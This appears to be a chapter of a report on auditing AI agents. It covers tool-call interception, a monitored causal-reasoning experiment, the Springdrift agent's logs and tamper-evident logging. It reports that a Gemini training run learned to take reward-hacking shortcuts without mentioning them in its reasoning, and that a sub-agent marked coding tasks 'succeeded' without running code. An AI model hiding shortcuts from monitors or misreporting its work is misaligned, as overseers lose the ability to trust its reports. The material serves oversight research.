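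Better records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policies and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded which agent made a call more reliably than who had delegated the task.

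Their evidence that current agents fall short is less direct, because it consists of security problems rather than measurements of missing logs. A scan of six open-source projects found 617 such problems, most of them tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The group built all the tools it used as evidence and has not yet fully audited a working agent.

### An experiment that logged each revision

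An ordinary log of tool calls doesn't show when an agent gave up one explanation for another. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, April 2026) tests a scaffold that records this moment.

The task is adapted from research on how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when the right objects are on it. The agent must find out which of five objects matter, and whether any one of those is enough or all of them must be present. At first, the machine might need objects A and B together. Once the agent has made it light up a set number of times, usually three, the rule changes without notice, for example so that C alone is enough.

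Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most elaborate one had several monitors and a four-stage plan that ran from testing single objects to verifying an answer. One monitor used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score from 0 to 10 how strongly recent events suggested that a reliable rule had stopped working. If the score was 6 or more, the scaffold logged the event, added a stage for investigating the change and notified the agent. This monitor could fire only once per run.

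The table covers the 157 runs of this agent in which the rule changed, from five sets of data:

| | Agent found the new rule | Agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor fired | 132 | 4 | 136 |
| Monitor did not fire | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 132 | 25 | 157 |

Alderete and colleagues calculate two rates from these counts:

sensitivity = 132 / (132 + 0) = 100%

positive predictive value = 132 / (132 + 4) = 97.1%

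The sensitivity of 100% means that this agent never found the new rule without a logged event. The monitor didn't catch every change, though. It fired in only 87% of the runs (136 of 157), and in most of the others the agent seems to have answered before it could observe any effect of the change. The positive predictive value is the share of runs in which the agent found the new rule, out of those in which the monitor fired. In the four failures, according to Alderete and colleagues, the monitor had correctly detected the change, but the agent misidentified the new rule or ran out of steps.

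They call the event a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for adapting to the new rule. That holds in this agent's logs, but the model can adapt without the event. In a separate, harder experiment, the new rule required C, D and E together. Among runs in which the agent kept experimenting after the change, the bare model, with no plan, monitors or logged event, found the new rule in 22 of 30. An agent with only the plan found it in 31 of 33 such runs, and one with the plan and monitors in 41 of 43. The monitors mainly kept the agent from answering too soon, reducing one kind of premature answer from 28% of runs to 6%.

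The model can revise its explanation unaided, so it may have done so in some of the monitored runs. Alderete and colleagues therefore claim only to have made a critical event easy to locate and audit, not to have made the model transparent. An auditor can confirm from the log that the monitor gave a certain score at a certain step and that the scaffold then changed the plan. Alderete and colleagues could have tested whether this caused the new answer by withholding the notice in a random half of the cases.

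A monitor also detects only what its designers anticipated, and detection may not help. When the machine responded to the right objects only 70% of the time, the monitor for random behaviour fired in 77% of runs. But the agent answered correctly in only 73% of them, compared with 77% for the bare model.

### Springdrift, an agent built for audit

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program that keeps one agent running for weeks, whereas the causal experiment kept nothing from one run to the next. The program is designed so that every decision the agent makes can be reconstructed. The agent can do research, write code and handle email, and it delegates much of this work to specialist sub-agents.

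Springdrift keeps ten stores for things such as facts, past cases, tasks and messages. In normal operation, it adds entries to these files but never changes or deletes any, and it works out the current state by replaying the entries in order. It reduces the weight of old facts without rewriting them:

confidence now = original confidence × 2^(−age / 30 days)

A separate log records every model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation, and links each one to the request that led to it. By default, Springdrift also saves a snapshot of its whole data folder every five minutes using Git, a version-control program. An auditor can compare two snapshots to see which facts the agent added in between, or restore the agent to an earlier state.

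Springdrift's safety layer checks inputs, tool calls and finished responses. Some checks use fixed patterns, while others have a language model rate how far an action departs from what the operator wants. Each feature gets a score for importance and another for magnitude. Springdrift multiplies the two, adds up the products and divides the total by the highest possible total. In one example, an email contains internal web addresses and technical details that an outsider should not see. The products for its five features add up to 64 out of a possible 125, giving a score of 0.51, which is above the 0.50 threshold for rejecting emails.

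If a score is too high for automatic acceptance, Springdrift uses fixed rules to compare the request with norms the operator has written. Each norm has a level, such as legal or professional, and a strength. Norms at a higher level win, and at the same level the stronger norm wins. If someone asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator has not reviewed, the operator's authority over such reports counts as a legal norm and outranks the request. Springdrift refuses and logs each rule it applied.

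Brady ran the rules on all 7,056 pairs of norms. They always gave the same result for the same pair, and making a norm stronger never weakened its position. But this shows only that the rules are consistent. The score comes from a model, and Brady's examples interpret one of the rules in two ways. In the report example, the rule prohibits the action because the operator's legal norm outranks the request. In an example about harmless research, the operator's norms also outrank the request, but there Brady says the rule applies only when a request overrides a norm. On that reading, the rule would not have stopped the report either. An auditor with a complete list of the rules applied would still need to know which interpretation the code implements.

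### What 23 days of records showed

Brady ran one Springdrift agent for 23 days, during which it logged 24,035 entries. For one request on 28 March, Brady could use the log to reconstruct the safety checks, the choice of model, six model calls and five tool calls over 56 seconds, without access to the running system.

In that same request, however, the agent was investigating faults in its own log. Some earlier requests were still marked "pending" with zero tokens, although their tool calls had returned data. About two weeks earlier, the agent had found that a whole day's detailed records were missing, though its summaries of that day survived. An append-only file protects existing entries, but it can't restore events the program never recorded.

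Another fault caused the log to attribute a sub-agent's words to the operator. When a sub-agent used a tool for asking the operator a question, the sub-agent's text entered the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it. Brady removed the tool from sub-agents after the main agent noticed the odd conversations.

The records also showed why an auditor should not rely on a "succeeded" status. Four of the five coding tasks the agent delegated had this status, although the sub-agent had only written about running code. The log of tool calls contained no code execution. Like Ash's false completion reports, these errors were found only by comparing what was reported with what the system had done.

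The deployment could not show that the safety layer made good decisions. The layer requested changes or rejected the action in 37% of 4,835 checks, a rate Brady attributes to active development. On 5 April, a misconfigured check rejected every response, even one-word acknowledgements. Brady did not remove parts of Springdrift to measure their effects, and chose the episodes in the paper as illustrations. These episodes show that detailed records can help an operator find faults, but not how often the records are complete.

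### Shortcuts that the written reasoning leaves out

The case for readable goals assumes that the text an agent writes reveals what drives it. Evidence from Google shows how training can weaken that link. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally sensitive to a model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning a shortcut, even if it kept taking it.

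*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. A shortcut here means a reward hack, a way of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
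| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem appeared to be growing in the solutions, but an overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was shrinking. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

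In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

One small run can't show how often other models leave out their shortcuts. But this model already left about one shortcut in nine out of its reasoning at the beginning of training, so written reasons can be incomplete even before this kind of pressure has had much time to act. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An auditor should therefore follow up when a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, but should not treat the lack of a mention as evidence that it took none.

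Developers could unintentionally create the same pressure in an agent. If the shop trained its agent to avoid runs in which a reviewer had read "I will skip the photo", the agent might learn to skip the photo without writing the sentence. Cheng adds that some models are good at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms all other current models on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test did not exist yet.

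### Logging outside the agent's reach

If the model's account is wrong, the auditor can still rely on records that other programs wrote, provided the agent could not alter them or decide what went into them. The payment service's entry meets this condition, but a log file the agent can edit and a summary a model wrote do not.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a design in which agents can only propose changes. A central program checks each proposal against fixed conditions, and only this program can make changes or write to the log. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000 and propose to spend $45,000 and $60,000. The program accepts one proposal and refuses the other, and logs the refusal with the condition that the refused proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that every decision produces exactly one log entry,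 whatever the agents propose. The proof does not cover badly chosen conditions or false information from outside, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs.

The log also needs protection from people who can reach the machine. One method links each entry *e* to the one before it with a hash *h*, a short fingerprint that a function *H* computes from the text:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Changing an old entry breaks all later links. But someone who controls the entire log could recalculate them, so Nian and colleagues rate digital signatures as stronger protection. Regularly copying the latest hash to a separate system would also help. Springdrift's Git snapshots contain similar links, and Springdrift can optionally send the snapshots to another server. This would make tampering easier to detect if the agent's machine could not overwrite the copies there.

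The shop's scaffold or an outside service should therefore record the audit points of the refund example, from the original email to the old and new memory entries, in storage that the agent cannot change. An auditor would also need the sender's verified identity, the version of the model and of each rule, and every change to the agent's instructions and permissions. Numbering the log entries would make gaps visible. Records this complete would contain customers' names, complaints and payment details. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with data-protection law but do not work out a solution. The shop would at least have to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

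With these records, an auditor can investigate the £45 refund without relying on the agent's explanation. The original email has no attachment, so the customer did not send a photo with it. The prompt contains the false note about photos, and the memory's history shows that the note came from an email the customer sent a month earlier. The auditor then replays the decision without the note. If the agent no longer pays the refund, the note is the probable cause, and the shop can search for other refunds that used it. If the agent still pays, the auditor can test the refund instructions in the same way. However, a habit that the model acquired in training would not appear as an entry in any of these logs.
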